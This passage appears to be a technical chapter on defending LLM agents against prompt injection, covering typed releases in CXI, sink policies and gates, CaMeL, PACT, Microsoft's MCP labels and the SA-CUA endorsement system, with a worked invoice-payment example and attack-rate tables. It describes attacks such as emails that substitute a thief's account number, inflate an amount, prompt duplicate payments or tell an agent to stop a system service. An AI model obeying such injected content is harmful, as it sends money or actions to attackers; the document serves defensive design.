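Endorsement in LLMbda also has a wide scope. In the banking agent that Garby and colleagues built, the tool that sends money requires a trusted recipient, and the tool that changes the user's password requires a trusted new password. The password tool would therefore also accept an account number that the agent had endorsed for a payment.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, replaces the general label with a *typed release*, a narrow, validated value that is taken from untrusted data and can be used for only one destination argument. The system, CXI, also ties each release to the current task, the policy version and any conditions on the action. Its gate checks these details before the tool runs.

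For example, the log of an automated software build may contain the path of the file that caused a failure. After validation, CXI can release the path for the `file_path` argument of an editing tool. Under that release, the path cannot be used to choose the tool, fill in a shell command or select what to build next. If the log contains the word "approved", copying that word into an approval field has no effect, because a release for that field must refer to an approval in the system's trusted records.

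A model may suggest the value, but its suggestion stays untrusted. Only trusted code can issue the release, after it has converted the suggestion to a standard form and validated it against trusted data. Santos-Grueiro calls this code a declassifier, although declassification usually means lowering secrecy and this operation raises trust. Each declassifier needs a declaration with six parts:

- the *input scope*, which states the untrusted sources it may read;
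- the *output type*;
- the *destination*, meaning the arguments for which it may issue releases;
- the *canonicaliser*, which does the conversion;
- the *validator*, which checks the result;
- *negative tests*, which are cases that it must reject.

A declaration may list several destinations, but each release is still valid for only one. If a validator for payment amounts is too loose, the mistake affects only payment amounts, whereas in a system with a single trusted label it could affect every tool that requires trusted data.

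The drawback is that someone has to write a lot of policy. Santos-Grueiro covered 24 sinks with 149 fields and wrote 141 tests for the validators. An audit of these policies initially found 18 problems, including releases without a stated destination, approvals written in ordinary language and validators with gaps in their scope. People who knew the system well wrote these policies for their own project, so a firm starting from nothing should expect to make similar mistakes.

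### A declaration for the invoice amount

For the payment assistant, a declaration for the amount could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input scope | The text and attachments of the one email that the employee asked the assistant to pay |
| Output type | A number with two decimal places, from 0.01 to 99,999.99, or "no amount" |
| Destination | The `amount` argument of `pay`, for one payment in the current task |
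| Canonicaliser | Removes a pound sign and thousands separators, so that "£1,250.00" becomes 1250.00; rejects other currencies and figures that could be read in two ways |
| Validator | Checks that the figure appears in the email, fits the output type and does not exceed the supplier's limit in the firm's own records |
| Negative tests | 0.00; −50.00; €1,250.00; 1.250; 100,000.00; a figure that is not in the email; a valid amount offered for the `account` argument; a release from yesterday's task |

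The quarantined model reads the email and proposes "£1,250.00", which is an untrusted string. The canonicaliser turns it into 1250.00, the validator compares it with the email and the supplier's limit, and the trusted code issues a release for `pay.amount`. If the model returns "no amount", the code issues no release, and the assistant has to ask the employee.

The figure 1.250 is among the negative tests because some countries use a dot to separate thousands. A canonicaliser that guessed could turn a bill for 1,250 into a payment of 1.25, or the reverse. Comparing the proposal with the email catches a figure the model invented or miscopied, but does not protect against the email's author.

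Suppose a thief changes 940.00 to 9,400.00 and the supplier's limit is 10,000. The transform works as declared and releases the false amount. The release records only that the figure came from this email and passed these checks. By declaring this transform, the firm has agreed to let the email's author choose any amount up to the limit, and a reviewer can see that before the assistant makes a payment. Lowering the limit reduces the possible loss, but the firm must then handle more genuine invoices by hand.

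### Who may declare a transform

A validator doesn't help if an attacker can rewrite its declaration. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) treats how to raise trust safely as an open problem because the validator has to be outside the language model and resist manipulation. Chinaei suggests a permission that auditors can trace, limited to particular values or transformations. A typed release in CXI fits that description fairly well.

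The developer or operator is the safest choice to write the declaration, because they can write it before any untrusted data arrives, test it and have someone else review it, as Clark and Wilson's separation of duties requires. But they have to foresee the task. If an assistant can pay invoices only from declared sources and nobody declared photographs as a source, it cannot pay an invoice that arrives as a photograph.

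The developer of a tool server often knows the data better. The developer of an accounting service, for example, knows whether its `total` field includes tax. But the server may be hostile or compromised, and a false declaration would then let its own data into privileged actions. Chinaei ranks server-supplied descriptions lowest of five trust levels, below even untrusted tool results, because a malicious server can use them to steer the agent.

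His system records a fingerprint of each tool's input schema at the first call and blocks later calls if the schema has changed. An operator could treat declarations the same way. This would catch a later substitution, but not a declaration that was malicious from the start, so the operator still has to approve any declaration a server proposes.

The privileged model can also decide what to endorse, if it does so before reading outside data. In the banking agent of Garby and colleagues, the model writes a program for the task, including any endorsements. It first practises on invented data in which every file has the same placeholder text, then writes the final version. Only that version runs on real files, so an attacker's file cannot influence which endorsements the program contains.

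This handles requests that no developer foresaw, but the checks are weaker. When a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the program endorses the account number and amount it finds there. Neither comes from a short list, so the log₂ *n* limit doesn't apply. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that the justification is the user's delegation, meaning that a user who makes this request has authorised the agent to trust the file.

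That reading is reasonable if the user wrote or checked the file, but much less convincing for an invoice that arrived by email. The employee asked the assistant to pay the supplier, and probably did not mean to accept whatever account number the email contained. An endorsement written in advance prevents the email from adding another, but it still lets through a thief's account number if the email contains one.

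A safer arrangement is to let the model choose only from transforms that the developer has declared. For a known supplier, the model could choose one that looks up the account in the firm's records. A new supplier has no record there, so no declared transform would be suitable, and an employee would have to confirm the account before the first payment.

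## Sink policies that require a declared transform

A declared transform protects the firm only if software blocks any payment whose amount has not passed through it. The *sink policy* sets this requirement for each argument, and the *gate* checks every proposed tool call against the policy before the call runs. The gate applies the same check even if an injected instruction led the model to propose the call.

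### Rules for arguments and for calls

Santos-Grueiro states the central rule of CXI with three symbols. W is untrusted data, D is a typed release, and X is a protected argument, meaning one that selects, authorises or sets the details of an action's outside effect. The rule is

W ↛ X unless W → D → X,

where the policy must have authorised D for that particular argument.

The arrows stand for influence, which includes more than copying. Suppose a trusted list contains the tools `pay` and `refund`, and an email leads the model to pick `refund`. The name came from the trusted list, but the email determined the choice, so CXI treats the name as derived from W. Perl's taint mode would not detect this influence.

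To apply the rule, the gate needs the set Π(X) of everything that may have influenced the argument. It accepts a value *v* for X if

every *a* in Π(X) may influence X, and at least one *a* in Π(X) authorises *v*.

The employee's request to pay an invoice may influence the amount, but it doesn't authorise a particular figure. A release for 1250.00 authorises only that figure. Raw email text may neither influence the amount nor authorise a figure. If the software no longer has a record of where an influence came from, the gate blocks the call.

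A matching rule covers the decision to make the call:

W ↛ Invoke unless W → D_call → Invoke.

"Invoke" includes retries, timing, order and the number of calls in a batch. Without this rule, an email claiming that the first transfer had failed could cause a duplicate payment, because every argument of the second call would pass its own check.

### Whole contexts, whole calls and single arguments

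The simplest gate keeps one label for everything the model has read, so it blocks every payment once the assistant has opened a supplier's email. It is easy to build because the software only has to record where each message came from.

A gate can also check each call against a single label, formed by joining the labels of the decision and all the arguments. This helps only if the software keeps untrusted text out of the model's context, as FIDES does with its hidden variables. Even then, if a payment's memo contains a reference number copied from an untrusted email, the whole call becomes untrusted and the gate would refuse the payment.

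A gate that checks each argument separately can require a trusted account and still accept an untrusted memo. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, prove that a common kind of whole-call rule cannot do this. Their proof compares two calls to `send_message(recipient, body)`. In the useful call, the user names the recipient and a web page supplies the body. In the attack, the web page supplies both. Such a rule either blocks both calls because each contains an untrusted argument, or tolerates untrusted arguments and allows both. A rule that requires only the recipient to be trusted allows the useful call and blocks the attack.

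*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, likewise recommends recording the source of each tool argument, because a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from untrusted values.

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to label arguments separately, and CaMeL's policies can also examine them separately, so Fan and colleagues are not quite right to present both systems as limited to whole-call trust. The proof still counts against whole-call rules, but it does not show that either system has to use one.

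Fan and colleagues' own system, PACT, gives every argument one of six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector (which object to act on) or control (a setting that changes the tool's behaviour). The tool's contract then sets requirements for each argument. PACT accepts a value *v* if

trust(*v*) ≥ minimum,

origins(*v*) ∩ forbidden = ∅,

obligations(*v*) ∪ required ⊆ discharged.

The value must be trusted enough, must not come from a forbidden source, and must have no outstanding checks. As with the join of labels, combining two values never raises trust, and the result keeps the origins and outstanding checks of both.

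In its most detailed form, PACT has a mechanism close to a declared transform. It also accepts a value that fails a requirement if a trusted procedure has issued a certificate for that value. The certificate specifies the failed requirement, the procedure and the roles it covers, and limits how far trust can rise. The value keeps the record of its origins.

Of the arguments to `pay`, the account is a target and the memo is content, but the amount fits none of the six roles well. PACT also doesn't check whether the model should make a call at all. Fan and colleagues exclude attacks in which the model calls a dangerous tool with trusted values, and a duplicate payment can be such an attack.

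### CaMeL's checks on labelled values

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind developed, attaches labels to the variables of a program. Its privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python before any outside data arrives. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. In simplified form, the plan is:

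```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model(email, "Bob's address")
send_email(to=address, body="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

An injected instruction cannot add a call to this plan but, as in Willison's original dual-LLM pattern, it can still corrupt a value. In this case, it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL's labels are meant to guard against such corrupted values.

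CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the plan, gives every value tags called *capabilities*, which record where the value came from and who may read it. The variable `address` inherits its source from `email`. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each policy as a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. In Willison's example, the policy for `send_email` requires a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the software can ask the user to approve the message.

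Nikolaou and colleagues give a comparable rule for payments. Written for `pay`, it is

always: `pay` is called ⇒ ¬(account is tainted ∨ amount is tainted).

This would stop a thief from supplying the account number, but it would also refuse every payment whose amount came from an invoice email. The policy needs an exception for amounts released by `invoice_amount`, the transform declared for this purpose. A CaMeL policy can contain any condition Python can express, so a developer could add the exception if the tags also recorded which transform released the value and for which argument.

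CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on CaMeL, checks the agent's plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that searches every possible path through those states for a rule violation. If it finds one, the language model can use the failing path to repair the plan before any tool runs. One of the paper's rules requires an agent to confirm which computer is affected before disconnecting it from the network.

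A firm could similarly require the plan to call `invoice_amount` before `pay`. That order alone would be a weak safeguard, because a plan could validate one figure and pay another. A separate check must still compare the release with the value passed to `pay`, and CaMeLoT leaves checks on concrete values to CaMeL's interpreter.

### CXI's gate

CXI does not need a complete plan in advance. It checks each action when the model proposes it, in six steps:

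1. **Canonicalise.** The software converts the proposed call to a standard form called the *action manifest*. The manifest records the call, whose authority it uses, the policy version and a snapshot of the system that the call will change.
2. **Check the arguments.** The gate applies the two conditions on Π(X) to every protected argument.
3. **Check the effects.** If the receiving program will interpret an argument as code or as a set of changes, the gate checks that trusted code has authorised the exact result.
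4. **Authorise the invocation.** The gate looks for an *invocation capability*, a permission to make this call. The permission names the tool and the operation, has an expiry time and limits retries. Unlike CaMeL's capabilities, it is not a tag on a value.
5. **Consume the capability.** A ledger marks the permission as spent on this manifest and returns a *lease*, which allows one execution. The ledger does this in a single indivisible step, so two simultaneous calls can't spend the same permission.
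6. **Execute.** The tool runs only with the lease.

Santos-Grueiro describes an implementation that runs the invocation check before the argument check. The order of the checks does not affect which calls pass, but the ledger must consume the permission only after they all pass. Otherwise a refused call would use up the permission that a corrected call needs.

Every piece of evidence refers to the manifest's digest. If a fault or an attacker changed 1250.00 to 12500.00 after the argument check, the digest would no longer match and the call would fail. A release for one call also cannot be combined with a permission for another.

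The ledger prevents a second admission but cannot guarantee that the bank makes exactly one transfer. If the connection fails after the bank accepts the payment but before it confirms, the assistant's software cannot determine whether to try again. Santos-Grueiro leaves this case to the integration with the outside service, which needs a way to recognise a repeated request, such as a unique payment reference.

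The argument check also depends on an accurate record of influences, which is hard to obtain from a language model. CXI handles this by controlling what the model can see when it writes each protected argument. With a hosted model, the model reads the untrusted text and proposes facts in one query. The software then assembles the protected arguments from trusted data and valid releases, or has the model write each one in a separate query that contains only that material. If the operator runs the model, the software can also block the model's attention from a protected argument to untrusted passages. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that this removes every trace of influence inside the model.

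### Authorising an exact effect

A typed release suits a date or an amount, but some arguments cannot be made that narrow. To fix a bug that an outsider reported, an agent must write a patch that depends on the report. The patch is long, and some of its lines will later run as code, so a policy cannot treat it as harmless text like a memo.

CXI uses a component called an *effect adapter* to work out what the receiving program would do with such a payload. The policy then authorises the result, which includes more than the text:

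| Payload | What the authorisation covers |
|---|---|
| Repository patch | The version of the code it applies to, the files it changes, their contents before and after, their permissions, and any links or renamed files |
| SQL statement | The parsed statement and its parameters, the structure of the database, the role it runs under, and what it may write |
| Shell command | The program and its argument list, the environment, the working folder, and limits on files, processes and network access |

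The text alone is not enough to authorise an action because the same text can have different effects in different situations. A patch that repairs one version of a program may break another. A relative file path points to a different file if the command starts in a different folder. An SQL statement that fails under a restricted database role may delete records under an administrator's. Authorisation for one situation therefore doesn't apply to another.

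The SQL entry adds to the parse-tree condition, which accepts a well-formed `DELETE` for the wrong invoice. A policy can also limit which records the statement may change, for instance to invoices from the supplier the employee named. For shell commands, trusted code builds the argument list from a permitted intention, such as running a project's tests, so a command string copied from a bug report never reaches the shell.

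The patch adapter rejects any patch that writes outside the permitted folders, disables the project's automated checks or adds code that runs during installation. These tests don't establish whether a patch is good, so one that weakens a password check in a permitted file can pass them all. CXI guarantees that the executed change is the one the validator approved, but the policy still relies on the validator to approve the right changes.

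CXI also refuses any call containing an argument that the policy doesn't classify. Suppose the payment service adds an optional argument, `pay_from`, that selects which of the firm's accounts to pay from. A gate that ignored unknown arguments would let an email influence this choice, even if `account`, `amount` and `memo` all passed. However, refusing such calls means that a routine update to the service can stop the assistant from paying anyone until somebody revises the policy.

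### A policy for a payment

An employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice in a particular email from Miller Ltd. The firm has declared three transforms. `supplier_account` looks up the account of the supplier that the employee named. `invoice_amount` extracts and validates the total. `memo_text` deletes invisible and control characters and limits the length. A policy for the payment could then read:

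```
POLICY for pay(account, amount, memo), version 3

THE CALL
    needs:           one unused permission to pay this supplier,
                     created from the employee's request in this task
    may depend on:   the employee's request
                     whether invoice_amount issued a release

account
    class:           protected
    accepts:         supplier_account, issued for pay.account
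    input:           the supplier named by the employee

amount
    class:           protected
    accepts:         invoice_amount, issued for pay.amount
    input:           the email selected by the employee

memo
    class:           data only
    accepts:         memo_text, issued for pay.memo
    label:           stays untrusted

ANY OTHER ARGUMENT
    refuse the call
```

The gate applies the policy as follows:

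```
GATE(call, task)
    m = standard form of call
    refuse if m has an unlisted argument or lacks a listed one

    for each argument x in m:
        r = the transform record attached to x
        refuse if r is missing
        refuse if the policy does not accept r.transform for x
        refuse if r.destination is not x
        refuse if r.task is not task
        refuse if r.input is not the input the policy names
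        refuse if r.value is not the value of x in m

    refuse if the call depends on anything the policy does not list
    p = permission to pay task.supplier in this task
    refuse if p is missing, expired or already used
    mark p as used for m, in one indivisible step
    execute m
```

The email has a small influence on the decision to pay, because `invoice_amount` issues no release if it finds no usable figure. This influence is declared in the policy's section on the call. In the call rule's notation, the existence of a release is the D_call through which the email may influence the decision. The email can prevent a payment this way, but it cannot authorise one.

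The memo needs a record of its transform even though the policy never treats it as trusted. The "data only" class requires that the payment service store and forward the memo without acting on it. If a memo could trigger an automatic workflow, it would need a protected class.

Three proposed calls illustrate the gate's decisions. In all three, the employee has authorised one payment and the email gives a total of £1,250.00.

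| Argument | Complete call | Missing transform | Release for another argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| `account` | Miller's account, from `supplier_account` | Miller's account, from `supplier_account` | A number from the email, released for `ask_employee.account` |
| `amount` | 1250.00, released for `pay.amount` | 1250.00, with no release | 1250.00, released for `pay.amount` |
| `memo` | "Invoice 4127", from `memo_text` | "Invoice 4127", from `memo_text` | "Invoice 4127", from `memo_text` |
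| Result | Executed | Refused at `amount` | Refused at `account` |

For the complete call, each record names an accepted transform, the right destination, the current task and the value in the call. The gate finds the unused permission, marks it as used and makes the payment. If the model proposes the same call again, perhaps prompted by another email saying the money never arrived, the gate refuses it because the permission has already been used.

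The call with the missing transform contains the same values. The quarantined model read the total correctly, but the software passed its answer to `pay` without running `invoice_amount`. The gate cannot check whether an unvalidated figure is correct, so it rejects all of them. The rejection came before the permission was used, so the software can run `invoice_amount` and propose the call again.

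The last call involves `ask_employee`, a tool that shows an employee a supplier's new bank details for confirmation. The firm lets this tool receive account numbers from emails, so a declared transform has checked the number's format and released it for that purpose. The model then puts the number into `pay`. The gate blocks the payment because the number was released only for `ask_employee`, whereas a system with one general "trusted" label would allow it.

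### Microsoft's prototypes

Microsoft has built parts of such a system into tools that developers already use. Its 2026 prototypes put labels in Model Context Protocol metadata, so clients that don't understand the labels can ignore them and still work. A label can apply to a whole tool call, its result or a single field inside either. In Microsoft's example, a call to post a chat message is labelled "untrusted" and "public", while its `content` argument is labelled "trusted" and lists two permitted readers.

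A server can publish a policy in each tool's metadata. Microsoft writes these policies in Rego, a language for access rules, and each policy returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". Microsoft added one function to Rego that finds the label for a given field and another that lets a policy fetch current information from the server through read-only tools.

The published example is a policy for messages to a Microsoft Teams channel. It allows the message if the agent's context is trusted. Otherwise, it fetches the list of channel members and allows the message if all of them may read the content. If some may not, it asks the user and names those members. This protects confidential information well, but it also allows an injected instruction to make the agent post a misleading message, as long as everyone in the channel may read it.

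The sample labels record integrity and permitted readers, but not which transform produced a value. The payment policy would need another metadata field to record the transform, and the software would have to stop a model or a server from forging that field. A client would also need to decide whose policies to accept, because a hostile server could publish a permissive one for its own tools.

Coverage was still partial as of June 2026:

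| Component | What it did | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Labelled results from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and results from private ones "private" and "trusted" | Operators had to turn the feature on, and each result had only a top-level label |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line | Kept one label for the whole context and checked selected GitHub tools | Experimental, behind a feature flag; did not cover all tools or other MCP servers |
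| Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents | Hid untrusted results in variables, offered a quarantined model and checked every tool call | Developers had to configure it for each agent |
| Microsoft's open-source gateway | Added labels and policies to MCP servers that lacked them | Supported selected tools in Microsoft's workplace servers |

Copilot CLI therefore applies its controls to the context as a whole, the coarsest of the levels described above. Agent Framework allows finer control because its variables keep untrusted text away from the main model. GitHub's labels are also imprecise. If an employee pasted a customer's email into a private repository, the server would label the customer's words "trusted".

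To add a server to the gateway, a developer must describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. MCP lets servers mark tools as read-only or destructive, and Microsoft suggests using these marks to set default policies. For example, a destructive tool could always require the user's approval. Such defaults save work, but they cannot require one transform for an amount and another for an account.

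Microsoft planned to work with the MCP community on a standard for labels and policies. Until one exists, an agent may not be able to interpret labels from another vendor's server.

### The work a policy requires

The payment policy protects only payments that pass through its gate. If the assistant can also run shell commands and the bank's access key is on the same machine, it could contact the bank directly. Santos-Grueiro lists many such routes, including helper programs, generated files, installation scripts and other agents. The operator has to block each one or make it pass through the gate. This is manageable for an agent with a few fixed tools but much harder for a general coding agent with a command shell.

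Delegation to another agent needs the same care. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents. A parent agent sends instructions and data through separate arguments, and the interpreter keeps values from tool results out of the instructions. The data keeps its labels when it reaches the other agent, so each agent can enforce the policy at its own tool calls. The paper tested only a trivial policy, so its results don't show how well a detailed one would work across agents.

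Someone also has to classify every argument. In the policies that Santos-Grueiro wrote for CXI, 85 of the 149 arguments were protected and 19 payloads needed their effect authorised. The right class depends on the tool. An argument called `query` may be ordinary text in one tool, select a record in another and run as a command in a third.

PACT tries to automate this by drafting contracts from the names, types and descriptions of a tool's arguments. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments, which is useful for a first draft that a person will review. A hostile server could also get a looser rule by describing a destination argument as message text.

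PACT also infers a value's origin, by looking for exact matches, applying rules and, in unclear cases, asking a language model. It was right 77.4% of the time on the same tools, and it uses the stricter label when its confidence is low. The gate's comparison is still deterministic, but the guarantee fails whenever a wrong guess labels an attacker's value as trusted. Labels that software tracks directly can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserted it into fixed text.

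Users may have to do some of the work. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's warning that users have to specify and maintain security policies. He is nervous about any design that requires this of ordinary users, since he finds such policies difficult himself. Asking for approval whenever a rule fails still leaves users to judge each of those calls, and many stop checking. The employee in the payment example should therefore be asked only about unusual payments, such as a supplier's first invoice or one with a changed bank account.

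Finally, every validator has to be correct, because the gate will enforce a faulty one too. If `invoice_amount` accepts a deposit as the total, the release will still pass the gate's checks on destination, task and value, and the gate will let the assistant pay the wrong sum.

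## Checking a value against independent evidence

A thief's account number has the same form as the supplier's, so a restricted type accepts both. To distinguish them, the software needs evidence about the supplier that the email's author could not have written.

### Robust endorsement

The rule for using such evidence comes from research on protecting secrets. A program that protects secrets still has to release some information, such as whether a password was correct. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced the requirement that attackers be unable to exploit such releases. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) applied this requirement to a small programming language. Under its definition, an attacker cannot affect what the program releases or whether it releases anything. An attacker who interferes with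 the program therefore learns no more than one who only watches it.

This is too strict for some harmless programs, such as a shop that sells information and lets untrusted customers choose what to buy. Myers and colleagues therefore added an `endorse` instruction and a weaker guarantee, *qualified robustness*, which treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything. A programmer should use `endorse` only where the security policy doesn't depend on the value. It therefore suits a customer's choice of product, but not the choice of account for a firm's payment, because the firm's policy depends on which account receives the money.

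*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) precisely defines *checked endorsement*, in which a program tests an untrusted value and trusts it only if the test succeeds. In the paper's example, a service must not release new data before a set time, and an untrusted requester supplies the time of the request. The requester could get the data early by giving a later time. The service can prevent this by endorsing the time only after checking that it is in the past. It must take the current time from its own clock, because a requester who supplied both times could falsify both and pass the check.

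Seip and colleagues build on this work in SA-CUA, their agent that operates a computer through its screen. Their version of *robust endorsement* lets an untrusted value affect whether it passes a check, but not what the check compares it with or how it compares them. This is looser than the 2006 definition for secrets, under which the attacker may not even affect whether a secret is released.

SA-CUA works in two steps. A component that never sees the candidate value forms an expectation from trusted sources alone. Ordinary code then converts the candidate to a standard form and compares it with the expectation. Write *K* for the trusted data, *E*(*K*) for the set of acceptable values and *v* for the candidate. The result is

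endorse(*v*) = *v* if *v* ∈ *E*(*K*), and a refusal otherwise.

The attacker controls *v* but nothing in *K*. If *E*(*K*) contains *m* values, the attacker can cause at most *m* + 1 different results, counting refusal. If a supplier has one account on file, an email can only make the check pass or fail. If five software packages are acceptable, a web page can also determine which of them the agent installs, so all five have to be safe.

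*Transparent endorsement* sounds similar but addresses a different problem. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) defines it as a ban on endorsing information that its provider could not have seen. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) gives the example of a program that violates the ban by endorsing a bid that the bidder cannot read. The ban would not stop a thief who puts a false account number on an invoice, because the thief knows the number.

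### The routes in SA-CUA

Before SA-CUA's planner can read a hidden value or use it in a consequential action, it has to choose an endorsement route. Each route gets its expectation from a different source:

| Route | Source of the expectation | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user's own words | An email address that the user typed |
| Contact book | A list of people that the user trusts | A colleague's address or GitLab user name |
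| Registry | An index that only trusted maintainers can add to | The program `htop` in the Ubuntu archive |
| Prior knowledge | A model that sees neither the screen nor the candidate | The name of a Python package, from a description of what it does |
| Approved website | A fresh search on an approved site | The address of a software project |
| Parsed command | One of the other routes for each part | A command that downloads a project |

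The instruction route accepts a value only if it appears as a complete term in the user's request. It rejects very short values and common words, which could match by accident. For email, the planner looks up a colleague's address in the contact book, and the software then reveals the inbox row whose sender matches exactly. The planner sees the sender but not the message's contents.

A registry is useful only if attackers cannot add entries to it. The Ubuntu archive meets this condition, but anyone can register a name on GitHub or on PyPI, the main index of Python packages. A match there shows only that the name exists, so SA-CUA requires another check.

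If the planner took its search terms from an attacker's post, the attacker could influence which evidence it found. SA-CUA therefore requires both the question and the search terms to come from trusted context. It also withholds the candidate value from the model that reads the results.

In one test, the user wanted a plugin for a text editor, and a discussion thread gave an address with one letter wrong in the plugin author's user name. A model asked to name the project from memory gave a different address, so the endorsement failed. The first search for confirmation also failed, but the second confirmed the model's address on GitHub, and the agent downloaded the genuine plugin.

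Shell commands are harder to check because one line can do several things. SA-CUA parses the command, determines what each program in it can do, and compares this with the abilities that the planner declared for the task. In one example, an injected instruction told the agent to stop the computer's printing service before downloading a project. The planner had declared only the abilities to download and write files, so SA-CUA refused to stop the service, whether that command came alone or joined to the download. It allowed the download on its own once a search had confirmed the project's address. The agent then ran a command that SA-CUA had rebuilt from the parsed parts, rather than the text from the page. The parser rejects loops, nested commands and programs it doesn't recognise.

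SA-CUA also has a route for values the user has left open. It checks only the value's form, so it provides the least independent evidence of all the routes. Any version number can pass it. For one task, Seip and colleagues suggest combining this route with a search of the official list of releases, but an attacker could still choose an old release with known flaws, because the list includes old releases.

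### The supplier's account and the invoice total

The contact-book route carries over to the payment example if the firm's supplier records replace the contact book. When the employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice from Miller Ltd, the software proceeds as follows:

1. It looks up Miller Ltd in the firm's records, using the name in the employee's request, and retrieves the account on file.
2. The quarantined model extracts the account number from the email. The number stays hidden from the privileged model.
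3. Ordinary code removes spaces and hyphens from both numbers and compares them.
4. If they match, the software releases the account for this payment. If they differ, it stops and asks the employee.

The lookup must not use a supplier name from the email, because the sender could then choose which record the software retrieves. The `supplier_account` transform described earlier already stops the thief, but the comparison adds a warning. If the two numbers differ, someone has tampered with the invoice, the supplier has changed banks or one of the numbers contains a mistake, and the firm needs to know in every case.

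A new supplier has no account on file, but the employee could type the number from a signed contract, which would satisfy the instruction route. A bank's confirmation that the account exists would be as weak as a match on PyPI, because the thief's account also exists.

SA-CUA failed a banking task because it had nothing to check an account number against. The user wanted to send $100 to Whole Foods Market and asked the agent to find the correct account number, which appeared only on an untrusted page. No attacker had changed the page, and an unprotected agent completed the task, but SA-CUA could not make the payment.

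Independent evidence can also improve the check on the amount. Earlier, a false total of 9,400.00 passed because it was below the supplier's limit of 10,000. If the firm has a purchase order for £940.00 including tax and delivery, the software can compare the two totals and reject the false one. An electricity bill has no purchase order, so the firm would need its own meter readings and the agreed tariff to check the total. Without them, it would have to rely on a limit.

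### Tests with substituted values

Seip and colleagues wrote 78 tasks in which the attacker replaces a value the agent needs with a false one of the same type. In every task, the agent could also find the correct value.

- In 40 tasks on a copy of the discussion site Reddit, the agent had to install the text editor plugin, and a comment recommended a malicious source.
- In 28 tasks in the email program Thunderbird, the attacker imitated a colleague or supplier, or planted a false unsubscribe link.
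- In 10 tasks on GitLab, the attacker asked for access from an account with a teammate's display name, or proposed a malicious source for software packages.

They compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an adaptation of CaMeL that writes its whole plan before it sees the screen. They also measured how many tasks each system completed when no attacker was present, using 36 desktop tasks from the OSWorld test suite and 99 tasks from UCM-B, a set of ten simulated websites.

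| Planner and system | Value attacks successful | Tasks completed under value attack | OSWorld tasks completed | UCM-B tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, unprotected | 43.6% | 53.4% | 58.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, CaMeL-CUA | 0% | 18.8% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA | 0% | 50.9% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, unprotected | 38.5% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, CaMeL-CUA | 0% | 29.5% | 8.3% | 19.2% |
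| GPT-5.6-Luna, SA-CUA | 0% | 69.2% | 38.9% | 49.5% |

Each attacked task had three runs with Qwen. The attack rate counts a task if the attack succeeded in any run, while the completion rate is an average over the runs. With Qwen, SA-CUA failed the task without carrying out the attack in 49.1% of runs, compared with 81.2% for CaMeL-CUA and 17.9% for the unprotected agent. With Luna, SA-CUA did so in 30.8% of runs.

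These averages combine very different results across platforms. SA-CUA completed 83% of the Reddit tasks with Qwen and 100% with Luna, but only 8% and 36% of the Thunderbird tasks. It completed 40% of the GitLab tasks with either model. The poor Thunderbird results matter most for the payment example, because some of those tasks involved collecting invoices from named suppliers while an impostor sent a false one. A trusted file listed the suppliers' addresses, so independent evidence was available. But the senders and subjects in the mailbox were blacked out, and the agent often ran out of steps.

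SA-CUA did better on 65 tasks in which an injected instruction posed as a necessary step. The unprotected agent carried out the attack in 46.2% of these tasks with Qwen and 38.5% with Luna. SA-CUA carried out no attacks and completed 86.2% of the tasks with Qwen and 81.5% with Luna. On 42 simpler tasks that did not require reading the injection, the unprotected agent carried out the attack in 4.8% with Qwen and 7.1% with Luna. SA-CUA again carried out no attacks, and completed 88.9% and 100%.

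In the set of 65, SA-CUA completed nearly every task when the user named the exact value, but only 83.3% with Qwen and 61.5% with Luna when the user just described it. If the user asks the software to follow whatever instructions are on a page, it has nothing to check them against. SA-CUA uses a classifier to identify such requests before the task starts, and asks the user for more detail.

The losses on the attack-free tasks are harder to avoid because some of those tasks required the agent to act on information it could not verify. SA-CUA also hides much safe content. With rules proposed by Luna, it blacked out about 62% of the trusted elements in the labelled screen captures. In successful runs with Luna, its planner used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many when repeated input is weighted by its discounted price.

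### Which mechanism stopped the attacks

No attacks succeeded against CaMeL-CUA either, but it completed few tasks. It failed every Thunderbird task with both models, so the lack of successful attacks there is weak evidence of how well it handles false values. An agent that cannot send a report to the right colleague may also be unable to send it to an impostor. The absence of successful attacks therefore doesn't by itself show which mechanism, if any, protected the agent.

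In the experiment mentioned earlier, Seip and colleagues tried to separate the mechanisms by removing SA-CUA's endorsement tools and its checks on actions while keeping untrusted on-screen text hidden. Three of the 78 value attacks succeeded in a single run with Qwen, compared with none in a single run of the full system. Hiding the text therefore accounts for much of the protection, because it keeps the attacker's arguments away from the planner. The difference between the two runs could be chance, and because the experiment removed several parts at once, it can't isolate the effect of each.

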